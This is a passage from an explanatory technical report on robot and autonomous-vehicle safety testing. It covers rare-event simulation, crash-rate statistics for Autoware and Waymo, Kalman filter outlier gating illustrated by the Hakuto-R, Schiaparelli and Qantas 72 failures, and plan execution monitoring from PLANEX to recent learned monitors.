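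Importance sampling corrects for drawing samples from *q* instead of *p*, but the estimate can still be wrong if *p* doesn't match the real world. If the offset's standard deviation is really 0.12 m instead of 0.10 m, the cart brakes too late about 43 times in 100,000 instead of 3. Rare failures depend on the extremes of the distribution, where engineers have the fewest recordings.

Long runs cause another difficulty when noise varies from reading to reading, because the weight for a run is then a product with one factor per reading. If each of 100 factors is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore dominate the average. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reports this kind of instability and reduces it partly by limiting what the search can vary. It also adjusts *q* in stages, each time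 moving it closer to the distribution that would give the most precise estimate. This approach can concentrate on failures found early and miss others.

### Accelerated tests of a driving system

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test track at the University of Michigan. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In the tests, Autoware also stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

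The simulator made the surrounding traffic more dangerous than normal and weighted the results to correct for this. It changed the behaviour of one nearby vehicle while the others drove normally, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the first part of the study. This should help keep the weights manageable, but the tests may rarely produce crashes that require two other drivers to make mistakes at once.

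Before testing Autoware, the team compared the simulated human drivers with Michigan's crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the records. This match in the overall rate doesn't establish that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a robot car that stops in a roundabout.

Autoware also crashes too often to show how much importance sampling can help. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce about 30 crashes. The method is much more useful for a system about as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles.

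An earlier test with the same simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 6,000 simulated drives. It gave Autoware's planner the true positions of surrounding objects and states of traffic lights, so the estimate leaves out sensor and perception errors. The paper put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times that of human drivers. Most of the apparent improvement relative to human drivers since then comes from a change in the human benchmark, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

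Liu and colleagues also tested 14 driving skills, and Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the test cases. They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run ended in a collision. Three runs are enough to reveal obvious failures like this one, but a case in which the car crashes 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing all three (0.8³).

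### Comparing two robot policies

Developers of learned policies often want to know which of two policies is better rather than how often either fails. Trials on real robot arms are slow, so studies tend to run few of them. Of the recent studies described earlier, one ran only five real trials for each policy and task, and another ran only ten.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and policy B in 5 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 35% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for A. A team needs nearly 40 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80% and 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for a false positive. It needs about 290 per policy to detect a difference between 80% and 70%.

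Testing both policies from the same starting scenes reduces the number of trials needed, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose that in 20 scenes, both policies succeed in 11, both fail in 3, and only A succeeds in 6. If the policies were equally good, a comparison that ignores the pairing (17 successes against 11) would show a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The six scenes where the results differed would all favour the same policy about 3% of the time.

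If a team runs all of policy A's trials in the morning and all of policy B's in the afternoon, a change in daylight or a worn gripper can look like a difference between the policies. Mixing the two sets of trials in random order avoids this. It also helps if the person who resets the objects doesn't know which policy comes next.

If a team checks the results after every trial and stops once the difference looks convincing, the false-positive rate rises above the intended 5%, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. The team should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, which sets stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checks.

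Even a careful comparison covers only the scenes, sensor conditions and software versions in the test.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected of human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but this is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted from the human rate. If crashes occur independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

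These results come from real traffic and need no simulated noise model, but the comparison depends on how Waymo calculated the human rate. Waymo raised that rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Uncertainty about underreporting therefore affects the size of the advantage but could hardly eliminate it.

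Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. It shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers as a group, including drunk and distracted ones. It doesn't show whether they crash less often than a sober, attentive driver would.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, handled underreporting differently. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). These judgements are subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo.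 But this separate team also found a large reduction with a different method, so Waymo's result is unlikely to be mainly due to its underreporting adjustment.

Teoh and colleagues also found that about half the Waymo cars in these crashes had no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because the rate of all police-reportable crashes was also much lower. The results for some smaller groups remain uncertain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but this is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

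Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were independent, but all its cars run similar software, so a faulty update could cause a cluster of crashes across the fleet. The published rates also combine many software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group. If the fleet drove 5 million miles a week and an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about seven a week instead of three or four. Even without the update, chance would produce seven or more in about one week in 18, so one such week would not show that the update had raised the rate. A fleet can also have a low average crash rate and still have a specific fault serious enough to require a recall.

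Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure was the minimum for a fleet with no fatalities and no changes to its cars.

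## Checking sensor readings during operation

A robot has to check each sensor reading as it arrives, before acting on it, by comparing it with a prediction, with other sensors or with what is physically possible. Any of these checks can also reject a correct reading, and one such rejection led to the loss of a Moon lander.

### The Kalman filter

Many robots compute their state estimate with a *Kalman filter*, a procedure that combines predictions with sensor readings and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It expresses uncertainty as a variance, the square of the standard deviation. In its simplest form, the filter tracks a single quantity, such as the warehouse cart's distance from a pallet, and repeats three steps:

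1. *Predict.* Subtract the distance the cart has travelled, according to its wheel odometry, from the last estimate. Add a variance *Q* to the estimate's variance to allow for odometry errors such as wheel slip. The result is the predicted range and its variance *P*.
2. *Compare.* Subtract the predicted range from the new reading. The difference is the *innovation*. If the sensor noise has variance *R* and is independent of the prediction error, the innovation has variance *S* = *P* + *R*.
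3. *Update.* Compute the gain *K* = *P*/*S*. The new estimate is the predicted range plus *K* times the innovation, and its variance is (1 − *K*) × *P*.

Suppose the predicted range is 5.0 m with variance 0.04, and the reading is 5.6 m with variance 0.01. The innovation is 0.6 m, its variance is 0.05, and the gain is 0.8. The new estimate is 5.48 m, close to the reading because the prediction was less certain than the reading. Its variance is 0.008. If *Q* is 0.032, the next prediction again has a variance of 0.04.

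Most robots estimate many quantities at once, using the same steps with vectors and matrices. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that a GPS position can also correct a drone's velocity, orientation and gyroscope bias estimates, because the filter tracks how the errors in all these estimates are related. For the same reason, a wrong GPS position can corrupt them all.

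### Rejecting implausible readings

An innovation of 0.6 m could be due to ordinary noise or to a sensor error. To decide which is more plausible, the filter divides the square of the innovation by its predicted variance:

0.6² / 0.05 = 7.2.

If the variances are right and the errors are normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It should be below 6.63 for 99% of readings and below 10.83 for 99.9%. The engineer picks one of these thresholds as the *gate*, and the filter rejects any reading whose statistic exceeds it. A 99% gate rejects the 5.6 m reading, but a 99.9% gate accepts it.

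At 10 readings a second, a gate set to accept 99% of good readings rejects a good one about every 10 seconds, and a 99.9% gate does so about every 100 seconds. Losing an occasional good reading does little harm, so the stricter 99% gate may be reasonable, but it would be a poor choice if every rejection stopped the cart.

Here, even the stricter gate accepts any reading within 0.58 m of the prediction, although the cart's braking margin is only 0.4 m. At 2 m/s, a reading that arrives 0.25 seconds late makes the pallet seem 0.5 m too far away. The statistic is then 5.0, so the reading passes. At 4 m/s, the same delay gives a statistic of 20, and the filter rejects the reading even though the range finder measured correctly. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a delay can cause the filter to reject an accurate measurement, and that repeatedly using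 late measurements can make the estimate diverge.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose the range finder's error grows by 1 cm with each reading. With a gain of 0.8, the estimate follows the drift closely, and the innovations average only 1.25 cm. After five seconds the estimated range is about 0.5 m too long, but the test statistic has barely changed.

Averaging the innovations can reveal drift, because they should average zero when nothing is wrong. But each one varies with a standard deviation of 0.22 m, so the cart would need about 2,900 readings, or nearly five minutes, before the average was three standard errors from zero. Setting *Q* to 0.0001, which treats the odometry as much more accurate, would make the filter correct its estimate more slowly. The average innovation would then grow to about 0.11 m, revealing the drift in about three seconds. However, the average would not show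 whether the range finder or the odometry was drifting, and a filter with such a small *Q* can also reject correct readings for a long time.

### Accepting readings again

When a filter rejects a reading, it skips the update, so its variance grows with the next prediction. After rejecting the 5.6 m reading, the cart's original filter has a predicted variance of 0.072 instead of 0.04. If the next reading is also 0.6 m longer than predicted, the statistic is 0.36 / 0.082, or 4.4, and the filter accepts it. The filter therefore ignores a single outlier but soon responds to a lasting change.

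This doesn't work in an *overconfident* filter, one whose computed variance is much smaller than its real errors. For example, the filter with *Q* at 0.0001 has a predicted variance of about 0.001. If the cart skids on a wet patch with its wheels locked and the predicted range ends up 0.6 m too long, the statistic is 33. If the gap stays at 0.6 m, the filter needs more than 400 readings, or about 43 seconds, before it accepts one.

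If the odometry also underestimates the cart's speed by 5%, the gap grows by 1 cm with each reading. After 100 rejections, the gap is 1.6 m and the statistic is 122. The square of the gap grows faster than the variance, so the filter never accepts a correct reading again, and the cart hits the pallet even though its range finder works.

Engineers can check for overconfidence in recordings made before the robot goes into use. The statistic should average about 1, so an average well above 1.3 over 100 good readings suggests that the assumed variances are too small. ArduPilot logs a similar ratio during flight, scaled so that the filter rejects readings above 1. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, values below 0.3 are typical with good sensors. A rise towards 1 can therefore be an early sign of a sensor problem, before the filter rejects any readings.

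ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that if the filter keeps rejecting GPS readings, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its position and velocity estimates to the GPS values. This prevents the filter from rejecting GPS indefinitely, but if the GPS is still wrong at the reset, the filter adopts the wrong position.

NASA (2020) recommends that spacecraft ground controllers be able to override the rejection test and reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup trajectory that later measurements do not alter. These measures are useful on a long cruise, but controllers may not have time to use them during a landing.

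### Hakuto-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace tried to land in the Moon's Atlas Crater. It estimated its altitude with an inertial unit and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports from a company briefing that the two values had converged during the descent. Then the ground below the lander dropped by about 3 km as it crossed the crater's rim.

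ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes what followed. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. The software treated the large difference from its own estimate as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The cliff accounts for about 3 km of that error, and drift in the uncorrected inertial estimate may have added the rest.

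The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s, the speed planned for the last moments before touchdown. At that speed, it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel, fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

ispace had included the rejection rule to protect the lander if the rangefinder failed. Under the rule, a large disagreement meant a broken sensor, which was a much more reasonable assumption for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the final site only about a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach.

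A gate that widened with growing uncertainty might not have helped in time. A 3 km jump would have passed a 99.9% gate only once the innovation's standard deviation reached about 900 m. A time limit like ArduPilot's would have worked much sooner, but it would also have accepted readings from a failed rangefinder. The software could instead have checked how the readings changed after the jump. If they fell at the same rate as the inertial estimate, a change in the terrain was more likely than a broken sensor.

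The company's second lander crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software fixes made after the first mission had worked. The rangefinder delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, a problem that a better gate could not have fixed. ispace (2025) considers it likely that the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

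### Voting among redundant sensors

A robot with several sensors for the same quantity can compare their readings. Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement but not to identify which one is wrong. With three, the robot can use the median, or middle value. If three range finders read 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0 m, their average is 6.4 m but their median is 5.1 m. One wrong sensor can't move the median outside the range of the other two, however large its error.

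Software usually also excludes a sensor that differs from the median by more than a set limit. A slowly drifting sensor can stay within that limit until another sensor fails. Suppose the limit is 0.5 m and the pallet is 5.0 m away. One range finder has drifted to 5.4 m, one is correct, and the third then fails and reads 9.0 m. The median becomes 5.4 m, and the 0.4 m error uses up the cart's whole braking margin.

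Voting protects only against independent errors. Three range finders that drift together as they warm up will continue to give matching readings. Sensors that work in different ways give better protection, but they are harder to compare because their readings also differ when nothing is wrong. For example, a laser and a sonar may measure the distance to different parts of the same pallet.

A drone can also compare whole state estimates. The PX4 autopilot can run several Kalman filters, each with a different combination of inertial units and magnetic compasses, and according to its documentation, it selects the filter whose data are most consistent. With a single filter, PX4 chooses the sensors before their data reach the filter. This guards against lost data, but not against readings so inaccurate that the filter and controller can't compensate for them. Even with several filters, an error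 in a sensor that they all use can affect every estimate.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people. Although the plane had pilots, its flight computers had ordered the dive by themselves, using bad sensor data, and the pilots' controls could not override them for nearly two seconds.

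The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the error to one of three units that supplied the flight computers with air and motion data. The unit sent brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. It had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. Some spikes affected the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Too large an angle can make an aircraft stall, so the computers lower the nose when the angle exceeds a limit.

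The flight computers used the median of the three units for most quantities, but the average of units 1 and 2 for the angle of attack. Airbus had made this exception after a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when two sensors close together on the right side of the aircraft were both wrong for a while and outvoted the correct sensor on the left. The redesigned software was meant to deal with this shared error, but it had a different fault.

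The new software still compared each unit with the median. If unit 1 or 2 differed from it by too much, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they excluded that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average of units 1 and 2 without checking it against the median or limiting how far it could jump. They stopped using the old value then because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on it while manoeuvring.

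A single short spike was therefore harmless, but if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted the second spike. The simulation that reproduced the first dive used a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a spike of 50.6 degrees, which gave an average of about 26 degrees. The median would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees.

The flight recorder captured 42 angle-of-attack spikes, and ATSB notes that the software filtered out all but two. The check was designed on the assumption that a disturbance would be over when the holding time ended. Nearly every spike was over by then, and this is the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the fault caused a dive.

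The aircraft's spare flight computers did not prevent a second dive. Each computer had two halves that calculated commands separately. During the first dive, the halves produced different commands because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different times, so the aircraft switched to other computers. These used the same algorithm and received data from the same faulty unit, and less than three minutes later they commanded another, milder dive.

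Airbus had considered single spikes during development, but the unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. The ATSB concludes that engineers could probably have found the fault by systematically examining how all types of input affected the software, especially when it switched between modes. Fault injection could also have helped. Suppose a tester injects two half-second spikes, with the second starting at a random time up to five seconds after the first. The second spike is present at the critical moment if it starts between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds after the first, which happens in 10% of runs. Fifty runs would miss the fault about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), while single-spike tests would always miss it. Airbus has since redesigned the software so that, according to the ATSB, wrong data from any one unit can't affect it.

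### Comparison with a physical model

A robot can check a sensor without a second sensor by calculating what it should read. In *model-based fault detection*, software predicts a measurement from the robot's commands and the laws of physics, and treats a large or lasting difference between the prediction and the reading as a sign of a fault. An innovation test is one form of this. The cart could also check its range finder against its braking command. If it has been sending that command for a second but the measured range is still falling at 2 m/s, either the brakes or the range finder has probably failed.

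The check has to allow for errors in the model. A loaded cart might slow at 1.6 m/s² and an empty one at 2.4 m/s². Starting from 2 m/s, they would travel 1.2 m and 0.8 m in the first second of braking. The software has to accept any distance between those two, so a range finder drifting by 0.1 m/s could pass. Weighing the load would allow a narrower range.

Simpler checks use physical limits. An aircraft's altitude above the ground can't be negative, and a cart can't jump 3 m between two readings. These checks need no detailed model, but they catch only gross errors, and the engineer has to apply each limit to the right quantity. The distance from a cart to the nearest object can change by 3 m between two readings if someone removes a pallet, just as the distance from Hakuto-R to the ground changed by 3 km.

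A model also gives little protection if it relies on the same wrong estimate that it is supposed to check.

### Schiaparelli

As described earlier, the Mars lander Schiaparelli's inertial unit saturated, leaving it with a badly wrong estimate of its orientation. That error turned correct radar distances into a negative altitude. Tolker-Nielsen explains that the software compared the altitude and changes in velocity derived from the radar with those from the inertial unit. It correctly detected that they disagreed, but after more than five seconds of disagreement it followed a rule to use the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.

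Schiaparelli therefore accepted correct radar readings that a rule like Hakuto-R's would have kept rejecting. The lander still crashed because its software kept using the wrong orientation to interpret the radar's distances. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error, and had not planned for an error in the orientation.

The negative altitude also explains why the engines stopped so soon. The software switched them off when the lander's estimated energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a limit. The large negative altitude gave a large negative energy, which met this condition at once. The engines stopped after three seconds, the minimum the software allowed, and the lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

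A second inertial unit of the same model would probably not have helped, because the same rotation would have saturated both. Other information on board contradicted the estimate that the lander was upside down. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, so it could not have been pointing at the sky. The lander had also been hanging from its parachute and swinging by less than 3 degrees, which it could not have done upside down.

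The inquiry recommends checking that altitude is never negative and that it doesn't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. It also recommends checking the orientation itself, and comparing altitude and acceleration with the values expected at each stage of the descent.

These checks would have shown that something was wrong, but the lander would still have needed a usable altitude. The inquiry suggests that the software could have worked out the lander's tilt from the radar, and that a landing might have been possible even after the saturation. This would have required a backup landing mode, which the software didn't have.

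## Detecting that execution has left the plan

A robot's actions can fail even when its sensor readings are accurate. The warehouse cart can correctly measure its distance from every shelf and still drive off without the box it was meant to fetch. An *execution monitor* is a program that compares what is happening with what the robot's plan should bring about.

### Shakey and PLANEX

One of the earliest execution monitors ran on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera at the Stanford Research Institute. A program called STRIPS planned a sequence of actions, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action starts, and by the facts the action makes true or false. For example, going from room 1 to room 2 requires the robot to be in room 1 and a door to connect the two rooms. The action makes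 it true that the robot is in room 2 and false that it is in room 1.

PLANEX, described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), dealt with surprises by keeping the existing plan and working out which part of it, if any, would still reach the goal. It used a *triangle table*, which records the conditions each action needs and which earlier action, if any, supplies them. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson rejected making a new plan after every action as too slow, since their computer took between 3 and 14 minutes to prepare a plan of four to seven actions from scratch.

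### A three-step plan

Suppose the cart has to drive to a shelf, load a box and carry it to the loading bay. Its triangle table looks like this:

| Needed for | True from the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: drive to shelf | aisle clear | | | |
| Step 2: load box | box on shelf | cart at shelf | | |
| Step 3: carry box to bay | door open | | box on cart | |
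| Goal | | | | box at bay |

To find out whether the cart can start at a given step, PLANEX takes the conditions in that step's row and every row below it. It leaves out those that this step or a later one supplies, because the cart will bring them about itself. Fikes and colleagues call the result a *kernel*. The cart's plan has four:

- The task is finished if the box is at the bay.
- The cart can start at step 3 if the box is on the cart and the door is open.
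- It can start at step 2 if the cart is at the shelf, the box is on the shelf and the door is open.
- It can start at step 1 if the aisle is clear, the box is on the shelf and the door is open.

Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels in this order and carries out the step for the first one that holds. If the cart fails to lift the box, the conditions for step 2 still hold, so the cart tries again. If a worker puts the box on the cart before the cart reaches the shelf, the conditions for step 3 hold and the cart skips the loading. If the box falls onto the floor on the way to the bay, no kernel holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

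If the cart learns that someone has closed the door while it is still driving to the shelf, no kernel holds either, so the cart can replan at once. A monitor that checked only the next action's preconditions would let the cart load the box and drive to the closed door.

PLANEX may also repeat an action forever if the action doesn't have its described effect, as Fritz (2005) points out in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field. A cart with a burnt-out lifting motor would keep trying to load the box, because the conditions for loading still hold after every attempt. A limit on the number of attempts prevents this.

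### When the robot's model is wrong

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives an example in which a robot has to push three boxes together. The robot's model of the building puts the first box in the wrong place, leaves out another box and shows a closed door as open.

The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it and adds it to the model. The conditions for the first step still hold, so the robot tries again by a different route. It finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture and corrects the box's position. The box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. The robot then reaches the closed door, and no kernel holds. STRIPS finds a route through two other doors, and then the last step of the original plan works again.

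Fikes presents this as an anticipated scenario, not a real run. The robot recovers because it eventually encounters each error in its model. PLANEX checks its conditions against the model, so it can't detect that the door is closed until the robot reaches it and updates the model.

Later monitors had the same limit. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumes that new information reaches the monitor as ready-made facts such as "the door is open", so another program must interpret the sensor readings. According to Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, current systems that plan a fixed sequence of actions keep a single assumed state of the world and replan when an observation contradicts it. This makes planning faster, but nothing in such a planner would make it send the cart to look at the door before fetching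 the box.

### Which differences matter

A robot's predictions almost never match the world exactly. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) gives the example of a drone that should be at an altitude of 5 m but measures 4.984 m. It would be absurd to abort the mission over that difference. If a monitor reacts to every difference, improving the model by adding detail also causes more false alarms, because the model then makes more predictions that can be slightly wrong.

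Kernels avoid this, because a difference counts only if it breaks a condition that the rest of the plan needs. The cart's plan still works if another box has disappeared from the shelf. The box the cart came for has to be there only until it has been loaded.

Engineers can calculate these conditions by working backwards from the goal, which is called *regression*:

conditions needed before an action = (conditions needed after it − facts the action makes true) + the action's preconditions.

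The action must also not make any of the needed conditions false. Before step 3, the box must be on board and the door must be open. Loading puts the box on board, but requires the cart and the box to be at the shelf. So before step 2, the cart must be at the shelf, the box on the shelf and the door open, as in the kernel above. Fritz notes that a kernel is exactly what this calculation produces, so the idea can be extended to planners that use richer action descriptions than STRIPS does.

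A monitor that stores a plan as a fixed sequence can report a failure when the task is still achievable with the plan's remaining actions. Suppose a cart has to fetch box A and then box B, and a worker brings B to the bay first. The stored plan expects B to be on its shelf, so the monitor finds no step from which the plan can continue, although the cart only has to fetch A. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, avoid this by storing only the ordering that the task requires and accepting any sequence that respects it. On standard planning problems, their monitor was 2 to 17 times faster than one for a fixed sequence and up to 2.5 times more robust. The problems were abstract and the monitor knew the true state, so the results are weak evidence about robots with noisy sensors.

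A plan can also break a rule even though it can still reach its goal. Fritz describes a woodcutter who must rest whenever she is tired. Her plan assumes that she can chop three times before resting, but she is tired after two. She could still carry out the rest of the plan, so a monitor that checks only whether the plan can reach its goal would let her continue. To prevent this, the planner can write its assumptions into the plan, such as "not tired" before each chop, and the monitor can discard the plan when one of them proves false. A cart that must not drive with a nearly empty battery needs a similar check.

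### Timeouts and layers of monitors

The simplest execution monitor is a time limit. *Habilis-β* (2026), for example, tests a robot policy in runs that typically last an hour. When a task cycle exceeds its time limit, the researchers record an intervention and reset the robot.

A timeout covers every cause of delay, including causes nobody anticipated, but it reacts late. If a cart should take 20 seconds to drive 40 m and the limit is 30 seconds, a wheel that jams after 2 seconds goes unnoticed for another 28. The timeout also doesn't show whether the wheel, the motor or someone standing in the aisle caused the delay.

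In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) combined layers of general and specific monitors on an indoor robot. Doherty and colleagues explain that the top layer might detect only that an action is taking too long, while lower layers look for specific problems, such as the robot repeatedly spinning in place.

A second layer could check every three seconds whether the cart has moved closer to its destination. This would detect a jammed wheel or a cart driving in circles. A third layer could compare the motor current with the wheel speed, which would detect a jam within a fraction of a second but would not detect circling. If a specific monitor misses a problem, a more general one may still detect it later. None of the three layers would detect a cart that arrives on time at the wrong shelf, so the plan also needs a check on the result of each action.

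Another approach is to predict when the robot should receive each sensor reading. Doherty and colleagues describe an earlier system that simulated the robot's planned path and calculated a time window for each expected reading. If a reading came outside its window, the robot switched to a recovery mode. This can reveal a problem much sooner than a timeout for the whole trip, but it also reacts to delays that don't affect the plan.

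### Monitors learned from earlier runs

A *model-free* monitor looks for signs that a run differs from normal ones, without predicting the effects of actions. *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI* gives the example of comparing an action's duration with earlier durations. If the cart's last 200 trips to a shelf took between 19 and 23 seconds, a trip that has already lasted 26 seconds is suspicious, even if nobody has set a time limit.

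The thesis *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics* used pattern recognition to classify a robot's behaviour as normal or faulty. A monitor trained in simulation also worked on a real robot driving around an office. Such a monitor depends on how well its training runs represent normal operation. If a new warehouse floor slows every trip, the cart's monitor may classify them all as faulty.

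*RoboMonitor* (2026) tests a learned monitor connected to a program that manages the steps of a task. In 40 trials of a real robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of those and completed 35 of the 40 trials. In 40 simulated trials of a sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures.

The monitor triggered no recoveries by mistake in 40 real trials, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% of trials, at 95% confidence. The monitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of observations. That may be fast enough for packing reels, but the warehouse cart would travel up to 0.4 m in that time.

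### Conditions attached to actions

Doherty and colleagues built their monitor for a 3.6-metre unmanned helicopter at Linköping University in Sweden. In their disaster-relief scenario, helicopters use an electromagnet to pick up boxes of food and medicine. A helicopter might drop its box, or fail to climb because the load is too heavy.

A general rule for detecting dropped boxes could require that once a helicopter carrying a box has climbed above 7 m, the box stays attached until the helicopter descends below 4 m. This rule misses a box that falls before the helicopter reaches 7 m. It also stops applying whenever the helicopter dips below 4 m, even if the helicopter isn't about to release the box.

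The team therefore attached conditions to individual actions. When a helicopter starts to pick up a box, the monitor adds a condition that the box must be attached to that helicopter within 5 seconds and stay attached until the helicopter starts the action that releases it. The control software sets a flag while each action is running, so the monitor can distinguish a deliberate release from a drop.

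The system can derive many monitoring conditions from the plan. For example, picking up a box establishes that the robot is holding it, and releasing the box requires this, so the monitor can check that the box is still held throughout the flight. A monitor that checked only each action's preconditions would not detect a dropped box until the robot reached the destination, perhaps several minutes later. Designers still choose which conditions to monitor, because checking some of them takes a lot of resources or requires manoeuvres that interrupt the mission.

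A plan omits some of the knowledge relevant to monitoring its execution. In *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, Konečný, Stock and colleagues note that planners use very abstract models, and propose a separate model of how actions unfold so that the robot can detect failures earlier.

A large general-purpose model can also write the conditions. *RoboMATCH* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to plan a robot arm's movements and specify what to monitor during each operation. For example, while the arm carries an object, the object must not move more than a set distance relative to the gripper. The model has to change this condition before the arm deliberately lets go. A small local program checks the conditions at every control step, because calling the large model each time would be too slow.

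If a measurement is missing, the local program reports it as unavailable instead of treating it as normal, and interrupts the arm during long movements. During short corrective movements of up to 10 control steps, the program records violations but doesn't interrupt, since brief disturbances are common when the gripper touches something.

On six tasks, the whole system raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.683. Better planning and varying the length of movements also contributed to that improvement, so it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor detects. The conditions are only as reliable as the software that tracks the objects. In one case, the tracker switched to the wrong bottle and caused a false interruption.

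### Checking conditions as readings arrive

A monitor must evaluate conditions such as "always" or "until" while the robot is still flying, so Doherty and colleagues use *formula progression*. After each new set of readings, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever still has to hold, and therefore doesn't need to store earlier readings.

The team also writes formulas to allow for sensor noise. If the formula requires the measured speed always to be at or below a limit, one bad reading causes an alarm. A more tolerant version requires that, at every moment, a reading at or below the limit arrives within the next second. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the monitor works like this:

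1. After one reading above the limit, a reading at or below the limit has to arrive within 0.9 seconds.
2. After a second high reading, it has to arrive within 0.8 seconds. The monitor drops the 0.9-second deadline, because meeting the shorter one meets both.
3. When a reading at or below the limit arrives, the monitor returns to the original formula.
4. If 11 high readings arrive in a row, the deadline has passed and the monitor reports a violation.

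This formula is easy to satisfy, because one low reading per second prevents an alarm even if the helicopter is flying too fast the whole time. A stricter version requires the speed to stay within the limit for a set period soon after any high reading.

If readings arrive late, the monitor can wait briefly for them before it evaluates the state at a given moment, but this delays every alarm by the same amount.

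Checking the formulas takes little computing time. On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer, updating one tolerant formula took between about 30 and 47 microseconds. Even with the most demanding sequence of readings, the computer could process about 2,500 of them every 0.1 seconds. Ten formulas would use at most 0.4% of its processing time, and the missions never needed more than a few dozen at once. Checking a one-hour deadline takes no more computing time than checking a one-second deadline. Obtaining and interpreting the sensor data takes much more work than checking the formulas.

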